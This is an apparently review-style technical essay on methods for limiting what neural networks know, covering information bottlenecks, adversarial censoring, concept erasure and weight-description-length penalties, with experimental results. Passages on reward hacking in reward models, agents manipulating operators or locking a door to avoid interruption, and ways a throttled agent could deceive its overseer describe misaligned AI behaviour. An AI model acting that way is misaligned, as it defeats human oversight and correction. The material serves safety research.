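Suppose the coin network's representation is a single number, z, drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3. The curve is centred on +1 when the first two flips differ and on −1 when they match. The two curves hardly overlap, so z carries almost exactly 1 bit of information about the flips. The KL divergence from the prior is 1.8 bits. It overstates the information because the prior is a single bell curve centred on 0, where z rarely falls.

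The last part of the network, the *decoder*, predicts the answer from z. If q(y|z) is the probability it gives to the right answer, the network minimises the average of

loss = −log q(y|z) + β × KL

which is a task loss plus a weighted penalty. The decoder's loss shows how much information about the answer that particular decoder can extract from z, so the method rewards usable information.

Developers have to find a good β by trial, because the theory gives little guidance. In the coin example, any β below 1 preserves the answer. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Alemi and colleagues found that an ordinary network misclassified 1.38% of the test images and one with β = 0.001 misclassified 1.13%. When β rose above about 0.01, errors rose sharply, because z then held less than the 3.3 bits needed to tell ten digits apart.

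Alemi and colleagues also tested the penalty on ImageNet, which has about a million photographs in a thousand categories. With β = 0.01, their network was right 80.12% of the time and kept about 45 bits of information per photograph. With β = 0, it was right 78.87% of the time and kept over 10,000 bits. Naming one category out of a thousand takes about 10 bits, so even the penalised network kept more than four times as much as it needed. The penalty also made the network harder to fool. When the researchers altered 30 pictures so that a network would mistake them for soccer balls, the unpenalised networks were fooled every time and the penalised one 17 times.

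Removing surplus information slightly improved accuracy on these tasks. Alemi and colleagues point out that their bottleneck method finds the irrelevant parts of the input on its own, whereas an earlier method, the variational fair autoencoder, requires the user to specify the sensitive parts.

### Charging only for the excess

The ordinary bottleneck charges for every bit about the input, including the bits that the answer needs. Fischer (2020), in *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck*, charges only for the excess:

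I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) − I(Y;Z)

This is the information Z gives about the input to someone who already knows the answer. In the coin example it equals the number of off-task bits, so Fischer's method is the closest of the bottleneck methods to the proposal.

In exact arithmetic, the conditional version gives the same representations as the ordinary one. Fischer's objective adds a reward of γ for each bit about the answer, which makes it equivalent to the ordinary score with β = 1/(1 + γ). The two versions differ in training, where Fischer replaces the fixed prior with a network trained to predict z from the right answer alone, and penalises the encoder only for what that network fails to predict. For the coins, this network would learn that z is near +1 when the flips differ and near −1 when they match, and the penalty would fall from 1.8 bits to zero.

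Fischer compared the two versions on Fashion MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing in ten categories. The conditional version was more accurate at every penalty weight. With γ = 1, both versions kept about 3.3 bits, the amount needed to identify one of ten categories. However, some of the ordinary version's bits were not about the category.

The conditional penalty can reach zero without losing useful information only if the input completely determines the answer. Suppose the network has to predict someone's report of whether the first two coin flips differ, and the report is wrong one time in ten. The best thing for the network to keep is still whether the flips differ. That holds 1 bit about the input and 0.53 bits about the report, so the penalty is 0.47 bits even though the network has nothing useless to drop. The next word of a text is also uncertain, so even a language model that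 kept only useful information would always incur some penalty, and developers couldn't treat the whole penalty as a measure of off-task information.

### Reward models

Researchers have tested bottlenecks most thoroughly on language models that act as *reward models*. To train a chatbot, companies commonly ask people to compare pairs of responses and train a reward model to predict which response people prefer. They then use reinforcement learning to make the chatbot produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The chatbot may learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes, which is called *reward hacking*. For example, people often prefer detailed answers, so a reward model may learn to give longer answers higher scores, and the chatbot may then learn to pad its own.

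*InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adds a bottleneck near the output of the reward model. A language model processes the response, an encoder compresses its output into up to 128 noisy numbers, and a small decoder turns these into a score. *InfoRM* starts from the conditional penalty, but its loss uses the KL divergence from a fixed prior, which also penalises useful information.

The first experiments used a model with 7 billion weights in place of human raters and treated its scores as the true scores. In one version, a quarter of the comparisons were deliberately mislabelled. When the chatbot trained against an ordinary reward model, its true score eventually fell while the reward model's score kept rising. When the reward model had the bottleneck, both scores kept rising.

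They then trained chatbots of the same size on real human comparisons and asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to judge the results. On requests for help, the chatbot trained with the bottleneck won 54.5% of its matchups against one trained on an ordinary reward model, lost 12.0% and tied the rest. A common defence against reward hacking is to penalise the chatbot for moving too far from its original behaviour. When the chatbot with the ordinary reward model was trained with this penalty, the bottleneck version won 49.0% of matchups and lost 19.5%. The bottleneck version's responses were also much shorter than those of the chatbot trained on the ordinary reward model without the penalty.

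The two reward models were about equally accurate on helpfulness comparisons like those used in training, at 73.72% with the bottleneck and 73.62% without it. The bottleneck raised accuracy from 40.63% to 46.87% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. One would expect this pattern if the penalty had removed features that fit the training comparisons but were irrelevant elsewhere. The best results came with β = 0.1, the strongest of the three penalties that Miao and colleagues considered.

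The theory doesn't guarantee that a bottleneck will remove a bias towards length. A bottleneck favours features that predict the answer using little information, and length is a single number, while judging whether a response is helpful takes much more information. A strong enough penalty could therefore remove the information about helpfulness and keep the length. *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* (2026) uses a similar objective to analyse a related problem, the shortcuts that language models take in their reasoning when training rewards only the outcome. It uses the objective as a way to think about training, not as the loss that developers use.

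If the human raters prefer flattery, the bottleneck will also keep information about flattery, for the same reason the coin network kept what it had learned about its careless grader.

A follow-up, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025), again compared the bottleneck with an ordinary reward model plus the defence against straying, using four language models of 7 to 8 billion weights. It found a weakness on prompts that test whether a chatbot avoids harmful answers. On these, the bottleneck version of Qwen2.5-7B won 29.7% of comparisons and lost 37.8%, while the Llama3-8B version won 25.1% and lost 27.3%.

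The researchers had noticed that, in the compressed representation, hacked responses lay unusually far from those the chatbot gave before reinforcement learning. They added a penalty on this distance, and the Qwen version then won 33.9% of comparisons and lost 27.1%. A compact representation can help detect unwanted behaviour as well as discard information. In the 2024 experiments, outliers in an ordinary reward model's representation didn't reliably correspond to hacking.

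*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) separates the factors that determine the true reward from those that only accompany it, such as length and style, and tries to keep the accompanying factors from affecting the score.

These results are encouraging, but a reward model's task is unusually narrow because it only has to output one number. A bottleneck in the reward model also does not limit what the chatbot itself knows, although it may remove some incentives to misuse that knowledge.

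### Agents that pay for what they observe

A bottleneck can also change how a system behaves. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *Robust Predictable Control*, trained simulated agents that lose reward for each bit they take from their observations but get a refund for bits they had already predicted. At each step the agent receives

reward − λ × [log φ(z′|s′) − log m(z′|z,a)]

where z′ is its representation of the new observation s′. The encoder φ gives the probability of z′ after the observation, and a predictive model m gives the probability it assigned to z′ beforehand, from the previous representation z and the action a. If the prediction was perfect, the agent pays nothing.

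On a simulated walking robot limited to 0.3 bits per observation, this method achieved a return (total reward) of 3,562, compared with 1,978 for a bottleneck with a memory and about 530 for bottlenecks that compressed each observation separately. In a driving simulation, heavily compressed agents overtook fewer cars and stayed farther behind the car in front. Overtaking and tailgating need precise information about other cars, so they incurred a larger penalty.

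This is promising for the proposal because manipulating someone also takes detailed information about that person. An agent penalised for such information might stick to simpler ways of doing its job. But it could also lower the penalty by making its surroundings more predictable, for example by locking the door so nobody can interrupt it. Eysenbach and colleagues tested neither possibility.

A bigger problem is that the penalty shrinks as the agent's internal model gets better at predicting the world, so this training rewards the agent for storing more knowledge in its weights. The agent could learn a great deal about its operators and then need very few bits to keep track of them.

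Eysenbach and colleagues also found that agents restricted to few bits often earn less reward on the task they trained for, and they think this drop is probably unavoidable. *Information Filtering via Variational Regularization for Robot Manipulation* (2026) applied a bottleneck to the part of a robot's network that turns representations into movements, to filter out redundant information.

### Language models

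A penalty is useful only if ordinary training leaves surplus information in the model. In 2017, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby proposed that neural networks go through a compression phase in which their layers discard whatever doesn't help to predict the answer. But as *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) recounts, later researchers found that this phase depends on the activation function, the simple formula that each unit applies to its input. They also found that errors in estimating mutual information can create the appearance of compression. *What do your logits know?* (2026) adds that even a language model's final outputs may contain information irrelevant to its prediction.

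Several projects in 2026 applied bottlenecks to language models, but none of their methods penalises a model for off-task knowledge during pretraining. *Reasoning as Compression* (2026) applies a bottleneck to the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, and values this text for the information it adds about the answer beyond what the question gives. *CAP* (2026) uses one in the reward for generating prompts that make a model act as if it had forgotten a subject. *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models* (2026) alters a model's output scores to make it harder for others to train a copy from them.

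Such a penalty would probably do little in pretraining, where the task is to predict the next word of any text at all. Knowing how con artists talk helps a model predict crime novels, so even Fischer's conditional penalty would mostly not apply to that knowledge. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026), which treats language model training as a form of compression, points out that the optimal encoder for this task would have to handle all of natural language. Almost nothing people write about is therefore off-task. A bottleneck might drop details that don't affect the following words, but it wouldn't remove a whole subject.

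The penalty excludes little of substance unless the answer is narrower. Developers could add the bottleneck during fine-tuning and use sound bridge designs as the right answers. The task would then not require knowledge of persuasion, but the weights would already contain what the model had learned about it.

### Knowledge that the penalty doesn't count

The bottleneck limits how much information the network carries forward about each input, not how much its weights store. Suppose a model has memorised 1,024 recipes for poisons, and a user asks for one of them by number. The representation needs only 10 bits to identify the recipe, and the decoder can then write out thousands of bits of instructions from its weights without adding to the penalty. A bottleneck tight enough to block this request would also block a request for one of 1,024 standard steel beams. Only a penalty on the weights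 would count the stored recipes.

Knowledge of poisons also incurs no penalty while the model trains on bridge briefs, because no brief calls for it. Training is therefore not pushed to erase it. The bottleneck may still garble a question about poisons, since the encoder has learned to pass on only what bridge designs need. This gives some protection against people who can only send the model text. But someone who has the weights can avoid the bottleneck by using the representation in an earlier layer. In Alemi and colleagues' ImageNet experiment, for example, the bottleneck was added on top of a network that other researchers had already trained, and that network retained all the information it had learned.

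A bottleneck present from the start of training can nevertheless affect what the weights learn. Fischer gave the Fashion MNIST pictures random labels, so that a network could do well only by memorising each one. Ordinary networks always began to memorise the labels after about 40 passes through the data. Networks with all but the weakest penalties had not begun to after 100 passes. The first steps towards memorising a picture probably raised the penalty by more than they reduced the prediction loss, because the network had to carry many bits about the picture before any of them helped.

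Random labels are an easy case, however, because they contain no pattern that would help a network classify new pictures. Facts about persuasion or poisons do help a model predict new text, so a bottleneck in pretraining would have much less effect on them.

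## Training an adversary to erase off-task knowledge

A bottleneck penalises a network for every bit of information it carries forward, so the penalty can't target only the few subjects that worry the developers. *Censoring out-of-domain representations* proposes a more selective penalty. A second network, the *adversary*, is trained to predict off-task facts from the first network's representations, and training alters the first network until the adversary fails. Edwards and Storkey (2015) developed the method in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary* to keep automated decisions from depending on a person's gender or race.

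### Reversing the gradient

Suppose a network reads census records and predicts who earns more than $50,000 a year, and its designers want the representation to reveal nothing about gender. Deleting the gender column isn't enough, because occupation and working hours give clues. Edwards and Storkey therefore train four parts together. An encoder turns each record into a representation R. From R, a decoder rebuilds the record, a predictor guesses the income, and the adversary guesses the gender. The combined loss is

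L = αC + βD + γE

where C is the decoder's error, E is the predictor's error, and D is the adversary's success, measured as the negative of its own loss. The numbers α, β and γ set how much each term counts. Training alternates between steps that change the adversary's weights to raise D and steps that change everything else to lower L. Without C and E, the encoder could defeat the adversary by producing the same R for everybody.

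*Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) uses *gradient reversal*, a common way to train the encoder and the adversary at the same time. The *gradient* is the list of numbers that measure how a small change to each weight would alter the loss. The adversary receives R unchanged, but the training software flips the sign of the gradient before passing it back to the encoder. If raising one of the encoder's weights would help the adversary, training therefore lowers that weight instead of raising it.

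Edwards and Storkey got a better trade-off between accuracy and equal treatment than an earlier clustering method, both on the census records and on about 100,000 hospital records with race as the sensitive attribute. They also removed printed text from photographs of faces without ever showing the network the same photograph with and without text. But the training was unstable. The encoder gets weak gradients when the adversary is too good and uninformative ones when it is too poor.

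### A margin for safe knowledge

Erasing everything about people would ruin a system that has to read English. The sketch therefore adds a *baseline*, a simple model of the world outside the domain that the developers already know to be safe, and penalises the network only for what the adversary can extract beyond it. The sketch gives no formula, but this loss fits its description:

network loss = task loss + λ × max(0, B − A)

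Here A is the adversary's average loss, in bits, when it predicts off-task facts from the network's representations. B is the baseline's average loss on the same facts, and λ is the penalty weight. The penalty is zero whenever the adversary does no better than the baseline. Meanwhile, the adversary is trained to lower A.

One of the sketch's example tasks is to play interactive fiction, games in which the player types commands to move through a story. The system should play well but understand human psychology no better than a baseline language model, which developers could check by testing whether it can predict conversations between people. Suppose the baseline predicts the next word of a conversation with a loss of 4.0 bits, and an adversary that reads the system's representations has a loss, A, of 3.4 bits. With λ at 0.5, the penalty is 0.3. Training then pushes the system to discard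 the information the adversary uses, until A rises to 4.0 and the penalty reaches zero.

Similar tests would use a simple model of psychology as the baseline for the sketch's newsfeed algorithm and a simple model of the surroundings for its chemist in the sealed box.

The margin also corrects a fault in plain gradient reversal, which rewards the encoder for making the adversary confidently wrong. An adversary that gets a yes-or-no question wrong 70% of the time is as informative as one that gets it right 70% of the time, because its answers can be flipped. If the baseline guesses at chance, the penalty does not reward the encoder for making the adversary do worse than chance.

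The penalty's effect depends heavily on the baseline, though. Early language models learned little about people, but a current one can write a persuasive letter. If developers used a current model as the baseline, the penalty would allow a game-playing model that could also write one.

### Who defines the outside of the domain

The first objection in the comments is that the adversary needs a very specific definition of what lies outside the domain. Without one, training will find the best-performing solution that this particular adversary doesn't detect. For example, a newsfeed algorithm penalised for being able to predict conversations might still learn which users buy things when they are lonely.

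One reply concedes that the method isn't robust to extremely capable systems, because it only makes learning about outside affairs less rewarding. In the sealed box, the incentive to learn obvious facts about nearby objects could be strong, and the incentive to learn distant or subtle facts weaker. This modest claim is probably the right one to make about any penalty.

Another commenter outlines an allow-list version. Developers would first build a censor that could remove all of the agent's knowledge, for example by penalising the agent for any ability to predict its inputs. They would then train the censor to hold no information about the permitted domain, so that it would not penalise knowledge of that domain. For the bridge model, they would need examples of bridge engineering but no list of dangers.

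The commenter admits that the examples might imply too small or too large a domain. People write inspection reports about steel partly to impress managers and avoid blame, so a censor that ignores everything in the reports would miss some knowledge of office politics. The scheme also requires keeping two adversarial contests in balance, and even one is hard to train.

The same commenter suggests a small test. A system that learns to translate between languages A and B, and between B and C, can often translate between A and C without any examples of that pair. Developers could censor translation from A to C and see whether translation from C to A disappears too. This would show how far the censoring spreads to closely related skills.

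### Facts that are the same for every input

Edwards and Storkey's adversary predicts gender, which varies from record to record. But much of the knowledge that worries developers, such as the fact that people tend to return favours, is the same for every input. An adversary can learn such a fact itself, so its success reveals little about whether the network it reads has learned it.

This difficulty comes up in the comments under a 2021 post by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans*. Christiano considers an AI trained to answer questions, which could score well either by answering honestly or by predicting what a human would say. Hiding information about humans might make the second strategy harder to learn.

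Christiano decides against this approach because human artefacts reveal how people think, and the questions and answers used in training already contain enough information to infer how humans see the world. He is also uneasy about relying on "security through obscurity", in which safety depends on keeping a fixed set of facts from an increasingly sophisticated system.

A comment below the post describes the problem with using an adversary. Mutual information is easy to define for something that could have turned out differently, but nobody can rerun training in worlds where humans are different. An adversary with plenty of time to study people learns the facts without the network's help, but if it has little time or computing power, the network may hold the facts in a form it can't decode.

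A partial remedy is to estimate usable information by training two copies of the adversary on the same data, giving only one the network's representations, and comparing their losses. But if both copies have learned a fact, their losses on it are equal even if the network has also learned it perfectly.

A related scheme, *throttling logical information*, restricts what a system may work out as well as what it may observe. Suppose an agent has to design a cure for cancer, and a human judge will accept or reject its plan. The agent must ask an overseer, which is a better predictor than the agent, before it runs any computation. Let J be the judge's verdict, K the results so far, and x the result of the new computation. The overseer permits the computation only if

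H(J|K) − H(J|K,x) ≤ ε

where H is entropy and ε is a small allowance. If the agent could use K to manipulate the judge, the overseer could use K to predict the judge, and would have refused some of the computations that led there. The agent could otherwise do as much chemistry as it liked.

The scheme has several weaknesses. If the overseer can already predict the verdict, no result reduces its uncertainty, so it permits everything. The agent also learns from each refusal that the computation was informative about the judge. As K grows, the overseer needs more time to read it, and may use that time to discover that earlier results weren't harmless. A permitted computation could be a capable program that looks for ways to deceive the overseer. The agent also may not need a detailed model of the judge to manipulate it crudely.

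The most basic problem is that a good cure is one an informed judge would accept, so finding one reveals something about the judge. An overseer that forbids all information about the judge therefore also forbids finding the cure. This is the problem of epistemic exclusion again, and here the intended goal itself is the link to the forbidden subject.

### What a fresh reader recovers

Experiments with adversaries have mostly used attributes that vary between inputs, which should be the easy case. Elazar and Goldberg trained small networks to predict either whether a tweet had originally contained a happy or an unhappy emoji, or whether it mentioned another user. The networks weren't supposed to reveal the race (with dialect as a proxy), gender or age of the tweet's author. The data were balanced, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

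Training an adversary alongside the emoji task removed some of the information about race from the network's representations, but far from all of it. During training, the adversary's accuracy on race fell to about 50%, which is chance. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the network and trained a new classifier, with the same architecture and data, to predict race from its representations. It reached 56.0% where the first adversary had reached 49.0%, and 59.7% on tweets that neither network had seen. When the network was trained without an adversary, a classifier reached 64.5%.

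The adversary's score is a poor measure of whether the encoder has removed the information. During training, the encoder only has to make the current adversary predict badly, and it can probably do this by rearranging the information instead of discarding it. A new adversary trained after the encoder is fixed doesn't have to keep up with these changes, so it may still recover the information.

Stronger adversaries helped only a little. Training against five at once brought the new reader down to 54.8%, and with ten the network couldn't learn its task at all. Larger adversaries did no better on this pair of task and attribute. *Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking* (2022) suggests training against several adversaries of increasing strength.

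Elazar and Goldberg also found that the tweets that consistently revealed their writers' race contained rarer words. They suspect that training had updated the network's entries for these words too few times to remove the information about race. If so, this is a problem for the proposal, because dangerous technical knowledge often involves rare terms.

### Overlearning

The networks in these experiments learned about race and gender, although their tasks didn't require it. In *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, Song and Shmatikov (2019) say a model is *overlearning* when it is trained for a simple objective but also learns to recognise things that aren't part of it. They tested two kinds of censoring, one with an adversary and one with an information bottleneck plus an extra penalty on the sensitive attribute. Each cell below gives accuracy on the intended task, then a reader's accuracy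 on the hidden attribute, both in per cent.

| Task, and hidden attribute | Guessing | No censoring | Adversary | Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender of a face, and identity | 53.5 / 1.4 | 98.8 / 33.7 | 97.9 / 30.2 | 97.7 / 10.6 |
| Indoor or outdoor, and type of scene | 56.2 / 1.4 | 91.4 / 31.0 | 90.8 / 12.6 | 89.8 / 2.3 |
| Age of a tweet's author, and identity | 45.2 / 6.9 | 76.2 / 38.5 | 58.0 / 34.3 | not tested |

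In the scene classifier, the bottleneck hid almost all information about the type of scene and lowered accuracy by less than two points. The adversary in the tweet classifier did much worse, lowering accuracy by 18 points while barely reducing the leak.

In the bottleneck version, most of the reduction in leakage seems to have come from the general penalty, which applies to all information about the input. Raising it made the hidden attribute harder to read, although it sometimes kept the network from learning its task. On three datasets, raising the penalty specifically on information about that attribute did not reduce the leak and still stopped the network from learning. Song and Shmatikov attribute this to another term in the loss, which rewards reconstructing the input and can outweigh the other terms.

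They also tried to undo the censoring by training a second network to recognise the hidden attribute, then training a small model to convert censored representations into ones like that network's. For the scene classifier censored with an adversary, accuracy at predicting the scene type rose from 12.6% to 19.7%. The gain was smaller against the bottleneck, which had discarded more of the input.

Song and Shmatikov trained gender classifiers on faces of a single race. Someone with access to the classifiers' representations could still identify the race of new faces about 61% of the time, compared with 62% for a classifier trained on all races and 43% for guessing. The features that distinguish male from female faces apparently also distinguish much else, including race. An adversary can't train on an attribute that never varies, so even if developers had thought to put race on a block-list,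 they could not have censored it with these data.

Censoring the last layer also left identity recoverable from the earlier layers. Song and Shmatikov built new identity classifiers on a gender classifier's inner layers, and after late censoring these usually beat classifiers trained from scratch. Censoring the first layer gave much better protection. At half strength it lowered gender accuracy by 1.7 points, and a new identity classifier built on that layer did 6.4 points worse than one trained from scratch, but at full strength gender accuracy fell by 45 points. Song and Shmatikov conclude that overlearning may be unavoidable for some tasks. That is plausible for faces, though their half-strength result suggests that careful tuning can sometimes do better than their conclusion implies.

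### Linear erasure

Because adversarial training is unstable and hard to verify, other researchers looked for an erasure method with a guarantee. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) provides one against linear classifiers, which multiply each number in the representation by a fixed amount and add up the results. The paper proves that no linear classifier can predict group membership better than a constant guess if and only if every group has the same average representation. To hide gender from linear classifiers, for example, developers need to make the average representation of men's records equal that of women's.

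LEACE erases information with a formula instead of an adversary. It rescales the representations so that they vary equally in every direction, removes the direction along which the groups' averages differ, and undoes the rescaling. Among all erasers of this kind, it changes the representations least. When it was applied to short biographies processed by BERT, an early language model, linear classifiers could predict gender no better than chance, while accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

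Belrose and colleagues also applied the formula at every layer of several language models to remove information about parts of speech, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. The loss of LLaMA 7B, a model with 7 billion weights, rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Removing the same number of random directions had no effect. Language models rely on grammar, so this result doesn't show how much the loss would rise if something narrower, such as persuasion, were removed. Belrose and colleagues call for tests on much narrower concepts.

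The guarantee for linear readers doesn't extend to nonlinear ones. Suppose a representation is a single number, which is 0 for every harmless chemical and either −1 or +1, equally often, for every poison. Both groups average 0, so a linear reader learns nothing, but a reader that squares the number identifies every poison. The later layers of a neural network can easily compute a square.

*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) calls erasure against nonlinear readers largely an open problem, and *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) notes that perfect erasure may remove other information too. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, made progress against these readers by reshaping the representations in many small steps. Their method keeps more useful information than earlier ones. It also works better on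 the representations of more capable models, which separate concepts more cleanly. If this holds for dangerous subjects, erasure could remove less of the useful information as models improve.

How much useful information is lost depends heavily on how closely it is tied to the unwanted concept. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) describes an experiment that gradually strengthens this tie. A reader's accuracy on the erased concept stayed at chance throughout, and unrelated information survived almost intact, but information tied to the concept faded as the tie grew stronger.

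### Erasing what the answer reveals

Sometimes the right answer itself reveals the sensitive fact, as with the variable that matched the coin network's answer 90% of the time. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, studied a case in which hospitals may want to share representations of chest X-rays so that others can detect a collapsed lung, without revealing which patients have had a chest tube. In the study's data, 88% of the images with a tube also showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without.

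Suppose a representation consists of one score, 1 for a collapsed lung and 0 otherwise. The average score is 0.88 for images with a tube and 0.11 for the rest. LEACE requires these averages to be equal, and one way to equalise them is to lower the score of every image with a tube by 0.77. Before erasure, every patient with a collapsed lung scored 1. Now those with a tube score 0.23 and those without still score 1, so anyone who knows the diagnosis can tell from the score who has a tube. He and colleagues prove that, for linear readers, whenever the answer and the sensitive attribute are associated, an eraser that equalises the overall averages must either destroy the linear signal for the task or leak the attribute among cases with the same answer.

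They therefore equalise the averages separately within each diagnosis. On the X-rays, this recovered most of the task accuracy that linear readers had lost under LEACE, and the leak within each diagnosis stayed close to LEACE's.

The result also shows a weakness in the sketch's margin. A natural baseline is a reader that sees only the right answer, since the network has to reveal that much anyway. After ordinary LEACE, an attacker that saw only the X-ray representations did worse than this baseline, so the margin would have imposed no penalty. But an attacker that also knew the diagnosis could still use the representations to tell which patients had a tube. To catch this, developers would have to give the right answer to both the adversary and the baseline, and penalise only the difference in their performance.

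### Removed, or hidden from one reader

A fact can remain in a representation even when the adversary fails to extract it. Censoring drives the usable information I_V(Z→S) towards zero for only one set V of readers, where Z is the representation and S is the unwanted fact. Removing the fact requires the mutual information I(Z;S) to be zero, or no greater than the right answer makes unavoidable. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no practical eraser can guarantee this in general without destroying useful information, because a representation could hold a fact in encrypted form.

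The difference matters most when developers erase a concept throughout training. A finished network's representations have not adapted to the eraser, but a network trained with the eraser in place can lower its loss by storing the concept in a form that the eraser misses. Belrose and colleagues leave open whether this would happen. *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* gives some reason for optimism. Its method finds directions in a language model's representations that correspond to unwanted concepts and removes them during fine-tuning. Models trained this way learned to write insecure code without picking up the broader misbehaviour that such training can cause. They had learned to rely on other concepts, which is valuable even if they could still have represented the unwanted ones.

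Like the bottleneck, censoring can leave knowledge in the weights untouched if no training input draws on it, because the adversary has access only to what the training inputs bring out. A relearning test can detect some of this knowledge by measuring how little new data is needed to restore it.

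## Penalising the amount of information stored in the weights

A penalty on the weights could directly count knowledge that a model stores but doesn't use in training, such as poison recipes in the weights of a model fine-tuned on bridge briefs. Bottlenecks and adversaries don't count this knowledge. To impose such a penalty, developers have to decide how many bits the weights hold. The usual measure is *description length*, the number of bits needed to write the weights down.

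### The cost of writing down a network

Hinton and van Camp, in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (1993), explain the idea with a sender and a receiver. Both have the same list of inputs, but only the sender has the right answers. The sender trains a network, transmits its weights, and then transmits a correction for every input on which the network is off. The receiver runs the network, applies the corrections and recovers the answers exactly. The length of the whole message is

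description length = bits for the errors + bits for the weights

A network that has memorised every answer needs no corrections, but its weights take many bits to describe. A network that always outputs the average takes few bits to describe but needs large corrections. The combined message of weights and corrections is usually shortest when the network has found real patterns, because a single pattern can shorten thousands of corrections.

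The number of bits needed to send a weight depends on how precisely the sender has to specify it. Hinton and van Camp therefore replace each weight with a bell curve, and training adjusts both its centre and its spread. A wide curve means that the network works about as well with any value in a broad range, so the sender can be less precise. The number of bits is the KL divergence between this curve and a prior that sender and receiver have agreed on, which is zero when the two match. If the prior is centred on 0 with a spread of 1, a weight centred on 0.5 with a spread of 0.1 takes 2.8 bits, and narrowing the spread to 0.01 raises this to 6.1 bits.

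Being vague about a weight reduces the number of bits counted, even though the sender still has to transmit an exact value drawn at random from the curve. Once the receiver has the right answers, it can rerun the training, recover the curve and work out which random bits the sender used to pick the value. Those bits have reached the receiver as well, so Hinton and van Camp subtract them from the count.

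They tested the penalty on a network with 521 weights, trained on only 105 peptide molecules to predict each one's effectiveness from 128 numbers describing it. On 420 other molecules, the unpenalised network's squared error was 0.967 times the error from guessing the average, so it had learned almost nothing that carried over. With the penalty, the ratio was 0.286. A simpler method, which penalises the squares of the weights, gave 0.317 after careful tuning.

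Training worked only because Hinton and van Camp raised the penalty weight gradually, from 0.05 to 1. When the penalty was at full strength from the start, the network soon stopped using its inputs and predicted the average for every molecule. This useless network had the lowest total loss of any they found, which they call "a serious embarrassment" for the principle or for their way of describing weights. With so few molecules, describing what a network had learned about peptides took more bits than that knowledge saved in correcting its predictions.

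### The keep-or-drop rule

Written as a training loss, the trade-off is

total loss = expected loss + λ × KL(q ‖ p)

Here q is the distribution of the weights after training, p is the prior, and the expected loss is the average loss of networks drawn from q. Achille and Soatto applied this penalty to deep networks. *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?* (Achille, Paolini and Soatto, 2019) used the same expression to define how much information a network's weights hold.

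Suppose a piece of knowledge takes b extra bits to store and lowers the expected loss by g. Adding it changes the total by λb − g, so the total falls, and the knowledge stays, only if

g > λ × b

As an example with invented numbers, if a bridge model's training score is the reviewers' grade and λ is 0.00001 per bit, storing 1,000 bits incurs a penalty of 0.01.

| Knowledge | Bits | Lowers the loss by | Cost | Result |
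|---|---|---|---|---|
| How steel bends under load | 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.01 | Kept |
| What flatters a reviewer | 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.01 | Kept |
| How a rare clay behaves | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.01 | Dropped |
| Which typeface reviewers like | 50 | 0.001 | 0.0005 | Kept |

The calculation doesn't depend on what the knowledge is about. Steel and flattery have the same numbers, so any λ that removes one removes the other. No λ keeps the clay and drops the typeface, even though only the clay matters to the intended goal. Because g measures only how much the knowledge improves the score, any gap between the score and the goal also affects what the penalty removes.

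Both g and b depend on what else the model has learned. Once a model can do arithmetic, it needs no extra bits to store whether 333 is prime. Similarly, once it has learned how people generally react, each further persuasion trick takes fewer bits to store.

In the sender's message, a bit of correction counts the same as a bit of weight. If there are N examples and the loss is the average number of bits per example, this means λ = 1/N, so the λ in the table is the value for 100,000 examples. For a language model trained on ten trillion words, λ would be one ten-trillionth per bit. Storing a 1,000-bit poison recipe would then shorten the message if it saved 5 bits at each of 201 places in the text. To exclude much, developers would have to set λ far higher, and the model would first lose rarely useful facts, some of which are dangerous. But knowledge of how people think helps to predict almost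 anything people write, so it would be among the last to go.

The penalty is better at separating general patterns from the accidental details of individual examples. Achille and Soatto trained a network on small photographs with random labels, which it could learn only by memorising them. The information it needed grew in proportion to the number of photographs. When they raised the penalty, the network abruptly lost the ability to memorise, at close to the strength their theory predicted. With the real labels, the information needed levelled off at an amount that depended on the data set but hardly on the number of photographs. A penalty of this kind might well stop a model from memorising one customer's address, but it wouldn't stop the model from learning a general lesson about customers.

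### Knowledge that no example uses

The rule looks more promising when developers fine-tune a general model on a narrow job. The poison recipes take up bits but don't help with a bridge brief, so g is zero and the rule drops them at any λ above zero. Whether fine-tuning actually removes them from the weights depends on two choices.

Whether the penalty erases information depends partly on whether the developers actually add the noise. Achille and colleagues measure the information in a weight by how much noise could be added to it before the loss rises. A weight holds no information about the task if adding noise to it makes no difference. But the noise in their measure is hypothetical, and they point out that a network may retain information it doesn't use, because nothing forces that information out. A developer could therefore report a low figure for a model that still holds every recipe.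 To erase the recipes, the developer would have to randomise the unused parts of the weights, store them at low precision, or delete them, as a group-lasso penalty does with whole groups of weights.

Developers also have to choose the prior, because the penalty doesn't count information the prior already contains. If they centre it on the weights of the general model, perhaps to protect useful abilities, keeping the recipes adds nothing to the penalty, while erasing them increases it. If they centre it on a model trained only on permitted subjects, the penalty applies to everything except permitted knowledge. This prior would work rather like an allow-list, though the model could still learn off-task knowledge that lowered the loss by more than it added to the penalty. Achille and colleagues leave the choice of prior open.

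They also prove that limiting the information in the weights limits how much information about an input the network effectively uses, so a weight penalty partly achieves what a bottleneck on representations does. A bottleneck on representations gives no such control over the weights.

### Drexler's distilled learners

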